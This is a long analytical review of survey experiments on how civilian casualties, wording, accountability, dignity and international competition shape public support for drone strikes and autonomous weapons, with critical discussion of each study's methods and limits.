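Walsh and Schulzke found a similar division among Americans. A high risk to civilians reduced an attack's chance of being chosen by 20 points among Democrats and 9 among Republicans, while a high chance of success increased it by 16 points among Democrats and 25 among Republicans. Any single figure for how much mission success people would trade for civilian lives, such as the 55 points above, is therefore an average across people who would trade very different amounts.

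### Is disapproval cheap?

Survey respondents give up nothing by saying they oppose killing civilians. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that such concern has not led people to oppose policies that kill civilians on a large scale. If he is right, these experiments may mostly measure what respondents think a decent person should say.

OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians* (2019) reports a YouGov survey of 2,000 people representing the general US population and 1,000 people who had voted for Donald Trump in the 2016 primaries. All of them first read that air strikes help to fight terrorism and protect American lives but also kill some civilians. Almost two-thirds of the general sample, but only 26% of the Trump voters, then agreed with the statement "The US should not use airstrikes if it means killing innocent civilians."

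Taken literally, the statement would rule out most air campaigns, which many who agreed with it probably did not intend. In a 2015 Pew poll, 58% of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists, although 80% were at least somewhat concerned that the strikes endangered innocent civilians. The YouGov statement also calls the victims "innocent" and gives no number of deaths, so respondents had little to weigh against a principle that almost everyone shares.

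Direct questions seem to exaggerate the effect of civilian deaths. Johns and Davies cite an experiment by Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler in which approval of military action was 17 percentage points lower when the question added that 2,000 civilians would die. They object that such a question practically gives respondents an argument against the war. In their own experiments, the number was one detail in a longer story, and the effects were modest. Even 50,000 predicted deaths reduced American support by only 0.36 points, or 6% of the scale.

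Respondents who merely wanted to appear humane should also have reacted to emotive language. Some of the Britons who read about Bushehr were told that the dead would be "innocent people", many of them women and children, but this did not reduce support. In another experiment, 1,910 Britons read a newspaper report about a British air strike that had killed 10 or 100 civilians, with a short account of one victim. Those who read the higher number found the strike less justifiable but did not feel significantly more uncomfortable. When the victim was a woman instead of a man, people felt more uncomfortable but did not find the strike clearly less justifiable. People who only wanted to look compassionate would probably not have answered this way.

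The conjoint experiments are a stronger test of concern for civilians, because respondents who spare them have to accept a less useful attack. But respondents lose nothing themselves if an imaginary mission fails. The tradeoff is harder when sparing civilians would mean the deaths of their own country's soldiers, and respondents then often put the soldiers first. In a separate part of their survey, Dill and Schubiger asked respondents to choose between strategies for the whole war. Raising American military deaths from 200 to 200,000 made a strategy about 33 points less likely to be chosen. Raising civilian deaths in Esor from 3,000 to three million made it about 20 points less likely, roughly the same effect as 20,000 American military deaths.

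Respondents did not necessarily value one American soldier at exactly 150 foreign civilians, because both lists of numbers went up in steps of ten and people may have paid more attention to how high a figure was on its list than to the figure itself. Johns and Davies used the same numbers for both groups, telling Britons that an intervention would kill between 5 and 5,000 British troops or local civilians. By their estimates, going from the lowest to the highest figure reduced support by about 0.8 points for troops and 0.45 for civilians, though the evidence that these effects differed was borderline. An OpenGlobalRights article on just war principles likewise describes the American public as more committed to national interests and the lives of its troops than to protecting foreign civilians.

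Concern about civilian deaths affects respondents' choices, but for many it is weaker than concern for their own side. To test whether it also affects what they do, researchers could give them a chance to write to a legislator, for example, or donate part of their payment to victims.

### Support during real wars

In February 1991, American aircraft bombed a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians, including many children. One poll found that 92% of Americans had heard about the bombing, but polls showed no fall in their strong support for the war. Walsh and Schulzke cite historical work by Mueller and John Tirman, who concluded that civilian deaths have had little influence on American opinion. American forces killed far more civilians in Korea and Vietnam than drones have killed since.

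In 2004, by contrast, support for the Iraq War fell sharply after CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Far fewer people suffered than in many bombing campaigns, but the cruelty was plainly deliberate. Americans could regard the bunker deaths as a mistake because of claims that the Iraqi army used the bunker as a command post. Larson and Savych, who studied press coverage and polls from several wars, found that many Americans trust their military to take care and therefore see civilian deaths as unavoidable accidents. Roblin's results would predict the contrast between the two cases, but two cases are not enough to confirm them, because the photographs also made the abuse vivid and the Iraq War was going badly by then.

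The experiments also conflict less with the 1991 polls than they appear to. In Johns and Davies's surveys, a few hundred deaths changed support by around 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. An ordinary poll, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, could easily miss a change that small during a war that was going well.

Outside experiments, people seldom learn a definite number of civilian deaths. Johns and Davies examined reports on Iraq in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 2003 to 2011. For most of that period, the newspapers mentioned civilian deaths less often than military ones, though the gap narrowed. They also often disputed the number of civilians killed or left it out. The monitoring group Airwars estimated that American-led air strikes killed between 7,745 and 12,561 civilians in Iraq and Syria from August 2014 to April 2019. The Pentagon responded with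 a count of 120 for 2018. Two people with the same tolerance for civilian deaths could disagree about the campaign because one trusts the Pentagon and the other trusts Airwars.

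## Whether a person or a machine selects the target

When pollsters ask about autonomous weapons without describing a specific use, most people object. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, cite an Ipsos survey in which about 61% of respondents worldwide opposed such weapons, and an American survey in which about 55% did. They point out that these figures may include general pacifists, who would object just as much to a drone with a human pilot. To measure how much of the opposition is to a machine selecting the target, a researcher has to ask respondents to compare the autonomous attack with a human-controlled attack on the same people.

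People can also oppose letting a machine select the target for different reasons. Outcome-conditional opposition depends on what they expect the weapon to do. Someone who opposes it because they think it will hit more civilians might accept it if it hit fewer. Principled opponents reject machines that decide to kill, whatever the results. Better technology could reduce only the first kind of opposition, so a ban that relies on public opinion is more secure if much of the opposition is principled.

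### A choice between two drones

In June 2022 Rosendorf and his colleagues questioned 999 Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform. Respondents first read that the United States had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a suspected training camp in a village, and the commander had to choose between a remote-controlled drone, whose target a human pilot selects, and an autonomous drone, whose target a computer program selects "without further human input". Both would keep the UN troops out of danger, but both might mistake civilians for insurgents.

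The researchers randomly varied what respondents read next. The control group learned nothing more. The others read that data from previous operations showed either that both drones had the same risk of misidentifying civilians or that the remote-controlled drone had a higher risk. One of the equal-risk groups also read that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. All respondents then said which drone the commander should use, and those who answered "neither" had to pick one.

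| What respondents read | Respondents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the size of the risk | 216 | 7% |
| Equal risk | 202 | 14% |
| Equal risk, and officers are accountable | 189 | 16% |
| Modestly higher risk with the remote drone | 188 | 62% |
| Much higher risk with the remote drone | 204 | 67% |

Rosendorf and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios, and the shares below the first row follow from those. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who did not, about 0.08 in the control group. Stating that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.011, and making the remote drone modestly riskier multiplied them by a further 10.24:

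0.08 × 2.011 × 10.24 ≈ 1.65, and 1.65 / (1 + 1.65) ≈ 62%.

The researchers kept the stated risks low because a strike likely to kill civilians might have seemed indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. They drew partly on figures suggesting that about one in eight people killed by American drones was a civilian. Even so, a modest difference in risk raised the share choosing the autonomous drone by 48 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 points either way.

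The effect of stating equal risks is much less certain, because it loses statistical significance if the researchers exclude people who could not recall the stated risk or weight the sample to resemble the country. A plausible explanation for the effect is that people otherwise expect the autonomous drone to make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the control version and estimated the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote one. Each percentage point of difference between a person's two estimates changed the odds of choosing the autonomous drone by a factor of 1.036, so closing the 18-point gap would multiply the odds by about 1.9, close to the doubling that the equal-risk text produced.

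When the two drones were equally dangerous to civilians, 86% of respondents chose the one flown remotely by a human pilot. Even a slight preference would decide a forced choice like this, so the figure does not establish a deep aversion to autonomous drones. Someone who would give up the pilot to save a single civilian would choose the remote drone, and so would someone who would never give up the pilot. The versions of the question with unequal risks begin to separate these two groups. About half of the respondents seem to have preferred the pilot only as long as that did not make civilians less safe.

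About a third of respondents still chose the pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians. They are the most likely to object to the autonomous drone on principle, particularly since the share choosing it was only slightly higher when its safety advantage was large (67%) than when it was modest (62%). But that increase is uncertain by about 9 or 10 points either way, so the larger advantage may have had more effect. Some of those who chose the pilot may also have doubted the data or thought that past operations were a poor guide to this one.

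Respondents outside the control group read that armed forces had already used the autonomous drone and recorded how it performed, while those in the control group could imagine an untested machine. This difference complicates every comparison with the control group. Some of the doubling in the equal-risk group may be a response to the drone's previous use rather than to its accuracy. The comparison between equal and unequal risks avoids this problem because both groups read about earlier operations.

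The previous section left open whether people would treat autonomous weapons more like cyber attacks or chemical weapons. Most of these respondents preferred a safer autonomous drone to an ordinary one, whereas Americans strongly dislike chemical weapons. But the sample was better educated than the country, and the operation's UN approval and terrorist enemy may have made any strike easier to accept. Peace Research Center Prague reports that in the later four-country experiment, people in each country responded similarly to information about risk.

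### The missing aversion in Japan

Respondents to a Japanese survey, also conducted in June 2022, seemed to show none of the expected aversion. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, asked people to imagine making decisions for Country A, whose forces were fighting in a city in Country B. If A sent soldiers, the casualties would be 10 of its own combatants, 100 of B's combatants and 100 of B's civilians. If A used autonomous weapons, it would have no casualties and B would have 100 in total. A second scenario replaced the autonomous weapons with remote ones, and a third replaced Country A with Japan.

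| Scenario | Would use the weapon | Would not | Difficult to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon, Country A | 48.8% | 24.0% | 27.2% |
| Remote weapon, Country A | 57.1% | 20.7% | 22.2% |
| Autonomous weapon, Japan | 58.4% | 19.8% | 21.8% |

Twice as many respondents would use the autonomous weapon as would refuse. But the alternative was a battle with 210 casualties instead of 100, so a respondent could dislike autonomous weapons a good deal and still choose them. The first row therefore can't show whether people mind a machine selecting the target.

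The remote weapon is the fairer comparison, and respondents were 8.3 points more willing to use it than the autonomous one. Arai and Matsumoto call this difference statistically insignificant, but it appears significant from their own figures. Even if different people had judged each weapon, the 95% interval would extend about 6.5 points either side of 8.3, which excludes zero. The same 445 people judged both, and those who accept one probably tend to accept the other, so the true interval should be narrower. The Japanese respondents therefore showed some aversion to autonomous weapons, though much less than the Americans. The Japanese respondents could answer that the decision was difficult, and they judged each weapon against soldiers, whereas the Americans had to rank the two drones against each other.

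The wording may also have reduced the gap. In the published English version of the question, the alternative is "unmanned weapons", a term that also covers autonomous weapons. Respondents who did not keep in mind that a person controlled the alternative would have had little reason to prefer it.

Beliefs about civilian casualties were strongly related to people's choices. Of the 153 respondents who thought autonomous weapons would reduce civilian casualties in Country B, 78% would use them, compared with 41% of the 165 who thought the weapons would increase casualties. However, Arai and Matsumoto did not vary civilian casualties at random, so people may have expected fewer casualties because they already liked the weapons.

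It is also puzzling that the 165 respondents, more than a third of the total, expected civilian casualties to rise, because the scenario ruled this out. It put B's civilian casualties at 100 if A sent soldiers and B's total casualties at 100 if A used autonomous weapons, so civilian casualties could not rise even if all of B's casualties were civilians. These respondents may have misread the scenario, or they may not have believed that an autonomous weapon would do so little damage. If many people discount such claims, announcing a low error rate will increase public acceptance of a real weapon less than it did for the imaginary American drone.

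Arai and Matsumoto received 1,200 responses and kept the 445 that passed their quality checks. They discarded, among others, those from people who clearly didn't understand the definition of an autonomous weapon or the setting. The remaining answers are therefore better informed but less typical of Japan. The researchers had aimed for at least 385 people, which gives a margin of error of 5 points in a random sample of the population, but that margin doesn't apply to an online survey with almost two-thirds of the answers removed. They also go too far in concluding that public attitudes were once negative and now tend to be positive. The earlier negative result came from a Dutch survey with a different scenario, so the contrast may have nothing to do with time.

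### Who answers for a mistake

Some philosophers object even to autonomous weapons that make few mistakes. They argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the mistakes that remain, because the commander could not foresee which target the machine would choose and the machine is not a moral agent. Others reply that responsibility in an army is already shared. A general is responsible for how he deploys soldiers whose individual decisions he does not control, and he could be responsible for a machine in the same way.

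In the American experiment, 16% of respondents who were told that officers would be accountable chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14% of those who were not told this, a difference well within the range of chance. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. Another survey of 1,037 Americans repeated the comparison and again found no effect.

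This leaves the objection about accountability unresolved. In the further survey, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. The sentence about accountable officers did not change these beliefs, so the experiment shows that a brief assurance fails to persuade people that someone will be held accountable. It can't show what they would choose if they were persuaded. Other survey evidence suggests that the effect would be small, because people who saw a gap in accountability were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who saw none.

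Researchers have also asked whom people blame when a strike kills civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2022), in *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments*, varied the weapon's autonomy and found that Americans blamed commanders and operators equally whatever the machine's role. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found instead that Americans blamed the drone's operator less as the machine became more autonomous. The later study used a representative sample and three experiments, but the disagreement is hard to resolve without knowing what each operator did in the scenarios, because a person who launches a weapon and can still call it back is more responsible than one who only watches.

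People may shift blame from the operator to the machine. Zernova and Rodionova tested this with 1,103 Russians in March 2023 (*Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones*, 2025). Each respondent read eight short scenarios about a conflict between two states, in which the actor was a human, a remotely piloted drone or a drone with AI. Respondents held humans most responsible, then drones with AI, then remotely piloted drones.

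The responsibility score combined ratings of how responsible the actor was and how aware it was of the consequences. A drone with AI could therefore score higher simply because it seemed more intelligent. Respondents also rated the drone, not the pilot or commander behind it, so the results cannot show whether blaming the machine reduces the blame placed on anyone else.

### Dignity and moral unease

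The dignity objection concerns the act of killing itself. A machine does not understand what it means to take a life, so critics say it treats its victim as a data point instead of a person. Better accuracy would not answer this objection. Sceptics reply that the victim may not care whether a human or a machine fired, and that soldiers often kill in undignified ways too.

A month after the main experiment, 836 of the American respondents answered questions that Rosendorf and colleagues combined into a scale of concern for dignity. They rated how much they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also read about a machine that would execute prisoners, and said whether it would violate their dignity more seriously. People who scored higher on the scale were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone.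 In the groups where the remote drone was riskier for civilians, this relationship was not statistically significant.

The scale measures several things. Somebody who thinks terrorists deserve dignity might object to both drones equally. But the statement that only humans should kill humans is close to a direct rejection of autonomous weapons, and people can agree with it without holding any view about dignity. If that statement accounted for most of the relationship, the result would show little more than that people who oppose autonomous weapons tend not to choose them.

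Other answers suggest that few Americans think about the question in terms of dignity. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference between the drones in this respect. Nobody in the control group of the main experiment used the word "dignity" when explaining their choice. Yet 41% of those surveyed thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do so, and they were more likely to prefer the remote drone. One respondent in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Others said that a machine would feel no compassion or could not make a moral choice to hold its fire.

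Dignity was much more prominent in Japan, where it was the most common reason for refusing to use autonomous weapons. Of the 107 people who refused, 51 chose dignity, 31 chose the lack of anyone to hold responsible, and 13 chose the possibility of technical failure. But respondents chose from a list that Arai and Matsumoto provided, and the dignity option read "it is against human dignity for machines to kill and injure humans". Anyone with a general moral discomfort with machines that kill would have found it the closest match. The list also omitted the fear that the weapon would mistake civilians for fighters, which was the most common concern among Americans writing in their own words.

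How people's objections to autonomous weapons rank depends a good deal on whether researchers supply the objections. In the 2020 Ipsos survey, about 66% of opponents agreed that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line", 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might malfunction. In the American experiment, fear of error appeared to matter most by a wide margin, followed by moral unease and then accountability. A person can agree with a moral statement when a pollster offers it and still act mainly on the fear of mistakes.

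### Moral convictions that depend on results

Not everyone who gives a moral reason is a principled opponent, as Horowitz and Maxey (2026) show in *Morally opposed?*. They ask separately whether a person holds an attitude as a moral conviction, meaning a belief about right and wrong rather than a practical preference, and whether the person is concerned with the weapon's inherent characteristics or with its outcomes. The answers define four kinds of reasoning.

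Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in a working paper with the same title, had described the two dimensions slightly differently, as morality and effectiveness, and had given the four types names. The names fit the later scheme roughly as follows:

| | Concerned with outcomes | Concerned with what the weapon is |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | "Moral outcome": the weapon is wrong if it kills more civilians | "Moral instinct": a machine should never decide to kill |
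| No moral conviction | "Operational outcome": the weapon is a bad idea if it fails | "Technology skeptic": machines like this are not to be trusted |

Someone in the top left-hand box may feel as strongly as anyone that autonomous weapons are immoral, but her reason is that they endanger innocent people. If convincing evidence showed that they endangered fewer, the same concern would lead her to support them. Only people with a moral instinct against the weapons are principled opponents in the full sense. Skeptics may be nearly as hard to persuade, because they tend to doubt the evidence.

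Horowitz and Maxey used two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey, to examine attitudes toward autonomous weapons. They found that moral conviction is common, that people oppose the weapons for a mixture of reasons, and that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This supports the view that only part of the opposition is based on principle. It also fits the American drone experiment, in which most people changed their choice in response to a lower risk to civilians and a minority did not.

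The fit is only suggestive, because nobody has classified respondents by their reasoning and then shown the same people a safer machine. The third who kept the human pilot could include both people with a moral objection and technology skeptics who didn't believe the figures. A researcher could separate the two groups by asking afterwards what error rate they expected. Skeptics would name a higher rate than the text had stated, while people with a moral objection could accept the stated rate and still refuse the machine.

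A demand for human control can also mix principle with doubts about reliability. Scientists from Estonia, Austria and Norway studied attitudes to uncrewed military ground vehicles. One of them, the psychologist Wolfgang Wagner, said that most civilians would accept self-driving ones only if a human controlled them "at all times". He also pointed out that the technology is still new, according to Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots study shows* (2022). People may want a human in control for the same reason that they want a driver in a car that is not yet reliable.

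Familiarity with AI does not seem to make people more accepting of autonomous weapons. *Adopting AI* (2023) compared representative American surveys from 2018 and 2020 on autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People with more familiarity and expertise were more likely to support all of these uses except weapons, and opposition to military uses rose slightly between the two surveys. This is weak evidence against the idea that people oppose autonomous weapons only because they don't understand AI. Two years is a short period, though, and people who know more about AI also know more about its mistakes.

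### Would better machines win people over?

Rosendorf and colleagues conclude from their experiment that if autonomous weapons eventually distinguish civilians from fighters better than human-operated ones do, "the public will support them", and regulations that depend on public opposition may not last. They advise campaigners for a ban to argue that automated killing is immoral as well as prone to accidents, because technical progress could defeat a case based on accidents alone.

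Their evidence shows only that most respondents preferred the safer autonomous drone to a remote one in a scenario where a strike was going to happen. The respondents did not say they wanted their country to own such drones, and some had first answered that they wanted neither. A person might choose the autonomous drone for the village in Nigeria and still vote for a treaty banning both sides in a future war from having any. She might worry that governments would fight more often if they had such weapons, or that a rival's drones would be less safe.

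Respondents also made their choice before anybody had died. The 2022 experiment instead asked Americans about strikes that had already caused collateral damage, and they approved of a strike less, and thought it less ethical, as the weapon became more autonomous. Psychologists studying other technologies have also found that people tolerate mistakes by humans more readily than mistakes by machines. Public support might therefore rise when an army announces a lower error rate and fall again with each error.

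Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote drones misidentify civilians in 60 of every 1,000 strikes and autonomous drones in 40. Someone choosing between them in advance would expect 20 fewer mistakes from the autonomous drones. But if each mistake by a machine provoked more than one and a half times as much anger as the same mistake by a pilot, the autonomous drones would cause more anger in total, because 40 × 1.5 = 60. Nobody has measured this ratio. To measure it, a researcher would have to state each weapon's error rate, then report the same accidental deaths for both, and ask for a judgement after each step. Walsh and Schulzke used this sequence in 2013 with precise and imprecise attacks, but a human chose the target in all of them.

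It is also unclear whether people expect machines to be less accurate when they aren't comparing them directly with humans. Zwald and colleagues found that the degree of autonomy had little effect on Americans' trust in a system's reliability, although it reduced "interpersonal trust", the kind people place in one another. The 300 Americans who estimated a risk of 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote one judged the two side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the missing human. If so, people who hear about a single autonomous strike in the news would fear error less than this comparison suggests, and some of their aversion would have to come from elsewhere, such as the loss of interpersonal trust.

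The objection may extend beyond weapons. People often prefer a doctor to a more accurate algorithm, for example, because they think the algorithm can't take account of what is unique about them. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment registered for May 2026 with about 1,500 American adults, was designed to compare decisions by autonomous weapons with decisions by AI judges under different systems of governance. If people objected equally to both, that would suggest they dislike machines deciding people's fate in general, and arguments specific to war would explain less of the objection.

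None of these experiments included a machine that makes no mistakes, which would be the most direct test of whether some people oppose autonomous weapons on principle. One group would choose between a remote drone that misidentifies civilians in 10% of strikes and an autonomous drone that does so in 9%. For other groups, the autonomous drone's rate would be 5%, 1% or zero. People whose opposition depended on error would switch to the autonomous drone at one of these rates. Those who still chose the human pilot at zero, and said they believed the figure, would be accepting civilian deaths to keep the decision in human hands. As a baseline, another group would choose between two drones that make no mistakes, to show how many people prefer a human when the choice does not affect how many civilians die.

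## How threats, legal criticism and wording change the answer

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, but it had only anecdotal evidence of public opinion. The next year Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about weapons that select targets without human involvement. Her results, in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, supported the campaigners. 55% opposed the weapons, nearly 40% strongly, while 26% supported them and 18% were unsure. In a second question, 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

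Some people had accused campaigners of creating this fear by using the phrase "killer robots". Carpenter tested this by asking half of the respondents about robotic weapons, in dry military language, and the other half about "lethal robots". She also varied the name of the ban campaign. The labels made almost no difference, but with 500 people in each group, the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, so she could have missed a modest effect. People may also think of films whatever the label; one respondent who was unsure about the weapons wrote of "the terminator in real life".

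Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. In the roughly 500 comments she had analysed, opponents most often wrote that machines can't judge a situation as well as humans, while supporters most often wanted to protect American troops. Yet people with military connections opposed the weapons more than the general public did, and active-duty troops opposed them most. That last result is weak evidence, because a general sample of 1,000 Americans probably includes only a handful of active-duty troops.

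### Carpenter and Horowitz on neutral questions

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added scenarios. Some respondents read that autonomous weapons would protect American troops, some that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) reports that support was significantly higher when the weapons seemed more necessary, but doesn't give the percentages. Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to say that public opposition puts the weapons in breach of the Martens clause.

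Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. She argued that researchers can get almost any answer with a leading question, so the best measure of public opinion is what people say without prompting. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to object if she had described robots running amok and slaughtering civilians. His scenarios presented possible benefits as facts and left out the drawbacks that her own respondents had raised. In her view, he had measured when people set aside moral concerns for practical reasons, which is different from measuring their conscience. She compared this with torture, which most Americans opposed throughout the Bush years even when pollsters described situations that favoured it.

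Horowitz answered that he had tested whether context changes opinions, which it did, and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so an answer given without context may be what political scientists call a "non-attitude", an opinion that the respondent did not hold before the question. A plain question isn't neutral either, because someone who dislikes all weapons will say no to autonomous ones. He left out a scenario in which the weapons performed worse, because Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed them. He wanted to know whether that opposition would persist after people heard good news about the weapons, and he expected bad news to increase it.

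In a comment under Horowitz's reply, Carpenter objected that he had drawn a conclusion about the Martens clause from a survey experiment that asked people to think only about military necessity. The law of war weighs necessity against humanity, and his scenarios did not address humanity. She said she had no objection to survey experiments as such.

They also disagreed about what his figures showed. Among his respondents who read no scenario, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Both scholars took this as confirmation of Carpenter's survey. Opponents outnumbered supporters in both samples, but by 10 points in his and 29 in hers. His convenience sample wasn't representative, which may explain some of the difference. Carpenter also pointed out that 50% remained opposed after reading his scenarios. She didn't specify which scenarios, and 50% is slightly more than the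 48% among those who read none, so the figure doesn't show how much the favourable scenarios reduced opposition.

Carpenter's survey is good evidence of how Americans reacted to the idea in 2013, when most had heard little about it, and of the reasons they gave. It can't show whether they would hold the same view after a year of public argument. Horowitz's experiment shows that opposition falls if people accept that the weapons would save soldiers or work better. It doesn't show whether they would accept this outside a survey, where opponents would dispute it. Because no scenario made the weapons worse than the alternatives, his results also can't show which way a real debate would move opinion. If opinion is this easy to change, it is also too early to say that the public accepts autonomous weapons.

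Carpenter's argument is weaker where she treats the protection of soldiers as a practical interest rather than a moral concern. Someone who changes her mind because a machine could save a young soldier's life is also following her conscience. One of Carpenter's examples also fails. She wrote that an experiment on nuclear weapons had found people willing to use them because the experiment ignored civilian deaths. A reader pointed out that in one version, the nuclear strike would kill 25,000 civilians and the conventional strike only 100, but the nuclear strike was twice as likely to destroy the target. In that version, 39% of respondents still preferred the nuclear strike.

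### If other countries build them first

*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans to test the effect of competition from other countries. Respondents who read that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons supported the weapons more. The paper concludes that security concerns can override opposition to weapons that many people consider taboo.

The result for allies does not fit this explanation well, because British or French weapons would not threaten the United States. Respondents may have taken development by other countries as a sign that the weapons work or are becoming normal. A researcher could separate these explanations by adding a version in which only a neutral country, such as Switzerland, is developing the weapons.

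Competition from other countries did not affect support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Someone can want their own country to build the weapons if its rivals do and still prefer an agreement under which no country builds them.

A 2025 Gallup poll suggests how much competition could raise support. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked them to consider other nations developing the weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 3,128 adults took part and that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%. Both accounts describe the question as being about other countries in general, although the Axios headline names China.

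Vigers and Lall do not describe any random assignment, and the same people seem to have answered both questions. If so, respondents could see what had changed, and some may have thought that the second question called for a different answer. In the same poll, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades. Most respondents already believed in a foreign threat when they answered the first question, so the second may only have reminded them of it.

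Another recent poll shows how easily wording can make threats appear to raise support. A memo from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, reports that only 21% of Americans support developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, but 71% agree that the United States should research and develop them to understand the technology and "defend against enemies who might use them against us". The mention of enemies may have contributed almost nothing to this 50-point gap, because people could agree with the second statement without supporting deployment. In the first question, 49% had chosen to research the weapons without deploying them and 21% would deploy them, so 70% already accepted research before enemies were mentioned.

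### Assumptions in polls about drones

Poll questions about drones often contain assumptions. In early 2013, Pew found that 56% of Americans approved of drone strikes when the question described the targets as "extremists". Approval was 65% in a Gallup poll that described them as suspected terrorists, and 75% in a Fairleigh Dickinson University poll that described them as a "threat to the United States". The samples also differed, so the wording may not account for the whole gap.

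Sarah Kreps's experiment on legality, mentioned earlier, also directly tested the effect of wording. She explained on Good Authority that poll questions are usually based on the government's claim that drone strikes hit terrorists. About 52% of her control group supported the strikes. Support fell to between 27% and 29% when the question raised doubts about whether the targets were fighters or mentioned the danger to civilians. Doubts about legal authorisation had no statistically significant effect.

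These are very large effects, but the experiment does not show that the true level of support is 28%. A question that mentions possible civilian deaths but not the attack a strike might prevent is also one-sided. Terrorist targets probably raise support. Peace Research Center Prague warns that American experiments on autonomous weapons often use them, which may artificially increase approval.

### Criticism from the UN and campaigners

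In public debate, people hear about civilian deaths from sources they may or may not trust. Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace studied the role of the source in a September 2013 survey of a national sample of about 2,000 American adults, described in OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*. Respondents read an argument from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior military officers), the UN or Human Rights Watch. The argument concerned military effectiveness, the sovereignty of the countries where the strikes took place, or the protection of civilians. The Joint Chiefs always defended the strikes, while the UN and Human Rights Watch always criticised them. A control group read no argument.

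Approval of drone strikes fell by 6 to 8 points when the UN or Human Rights Watch argued that the strikes violated sovereignty or did too little to protect civilians, and by about half as much when they argued that the strikes did not work. The Joint Chiefs' arguments had little effect. Kreps and Wallace had expected it to be hard to persuade people with international law, because fear of terrorism tends to make people less patient with legal limits. The result supports the findings of an earlier experiment of theirs. Those findings also held when they adjusted the sample to match the national balance of Democrats and Republicans, as they explained on Just Security.

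The Joint Chiefs may have changed few minds because Americans had already heard their case. Officials had defended the strikes for years, with support from both parties, so the control group probably knew the argument too. No participant read a general criticising drone strikes or a UN official defending them, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position, or show whether the government is unpersuasive in general.

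A later experiment, part of the YouGov survey of Trump's 2016 primary voters described earlier, suggests that military leaders can be very persuasive when they criticise air strikes. OpenGlobalRights reports that opposition to air strikes that kill civilians was 12 points higher among those who read that military leaders argued against them. Citing American human rights organisations raised opposition by 4 points, and a statement that killing innocent people often violates international norms and treaties raised it by 5. These voters may trust officers more than activists. They may also have been more impressed because officers seemed to be arguing against their own side's interests.

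Peace Science Digest's *International Influence on U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* reports that criticism lowered support by an average of about 7 points in Kreps and Wallace's sample of 2,394. It presents this to campaigners as enough to change the majority view, but that depends on how high support is to begin with. A 7-point fall would reduce the 52% support in Kreps's control group to a minority, while the 65% in the Gallup poll would remain a majority.

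### Drones compared with other weapons

Neither the polls nor Kreps and Wallace's experiment asked people what they would do instead of using drones. openDemocracy's *When it comes to drones, do Americans really care about international law?* objects that unless respondents can compare drones with an alternative, such as ground troops, it is impossible to know how much of the support for drones comes from a wish to keep American soldiers alive. A voter who dislikes illegal strikes might still prefer them to an operation in which Americans die.

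CNAS, a Washington think tank, made the same complaint about polls and designed a survey to address it. In November 2015, a representative sample of 2,148 Americans read about planned air strikes and chose between drones, crewed aircraft, either one, or no strike. The survey varied the risks and whether there was agreement that the strikes were legal.

Danger to aircrew had the largest effect on the choice of aircraft. When the enemy had strong air defences, 58% chose drones, compared with 23% when it had none. The share who wanted no strike hardly changed, so drones made people less willing to risk pilots without making many more willing to bomb. When civilians were near the target, respondents were twice as likely to want no strike, and more chose crewed aircraft (25%) than drones (16%).

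Disagreement about legality made Kreps and Wallace's respondents more likely to reject the strike, but it hardly changed their preference between drones and crewed aircraft. It made little difference whether the dispute concerned American or international law. The respondents may have been reacting to illegal air strikes in general rather than to drones. Campaigners therefore can't assume that a legal argument against drone strikes would leave people content with the same strikes by crewed aircraft.

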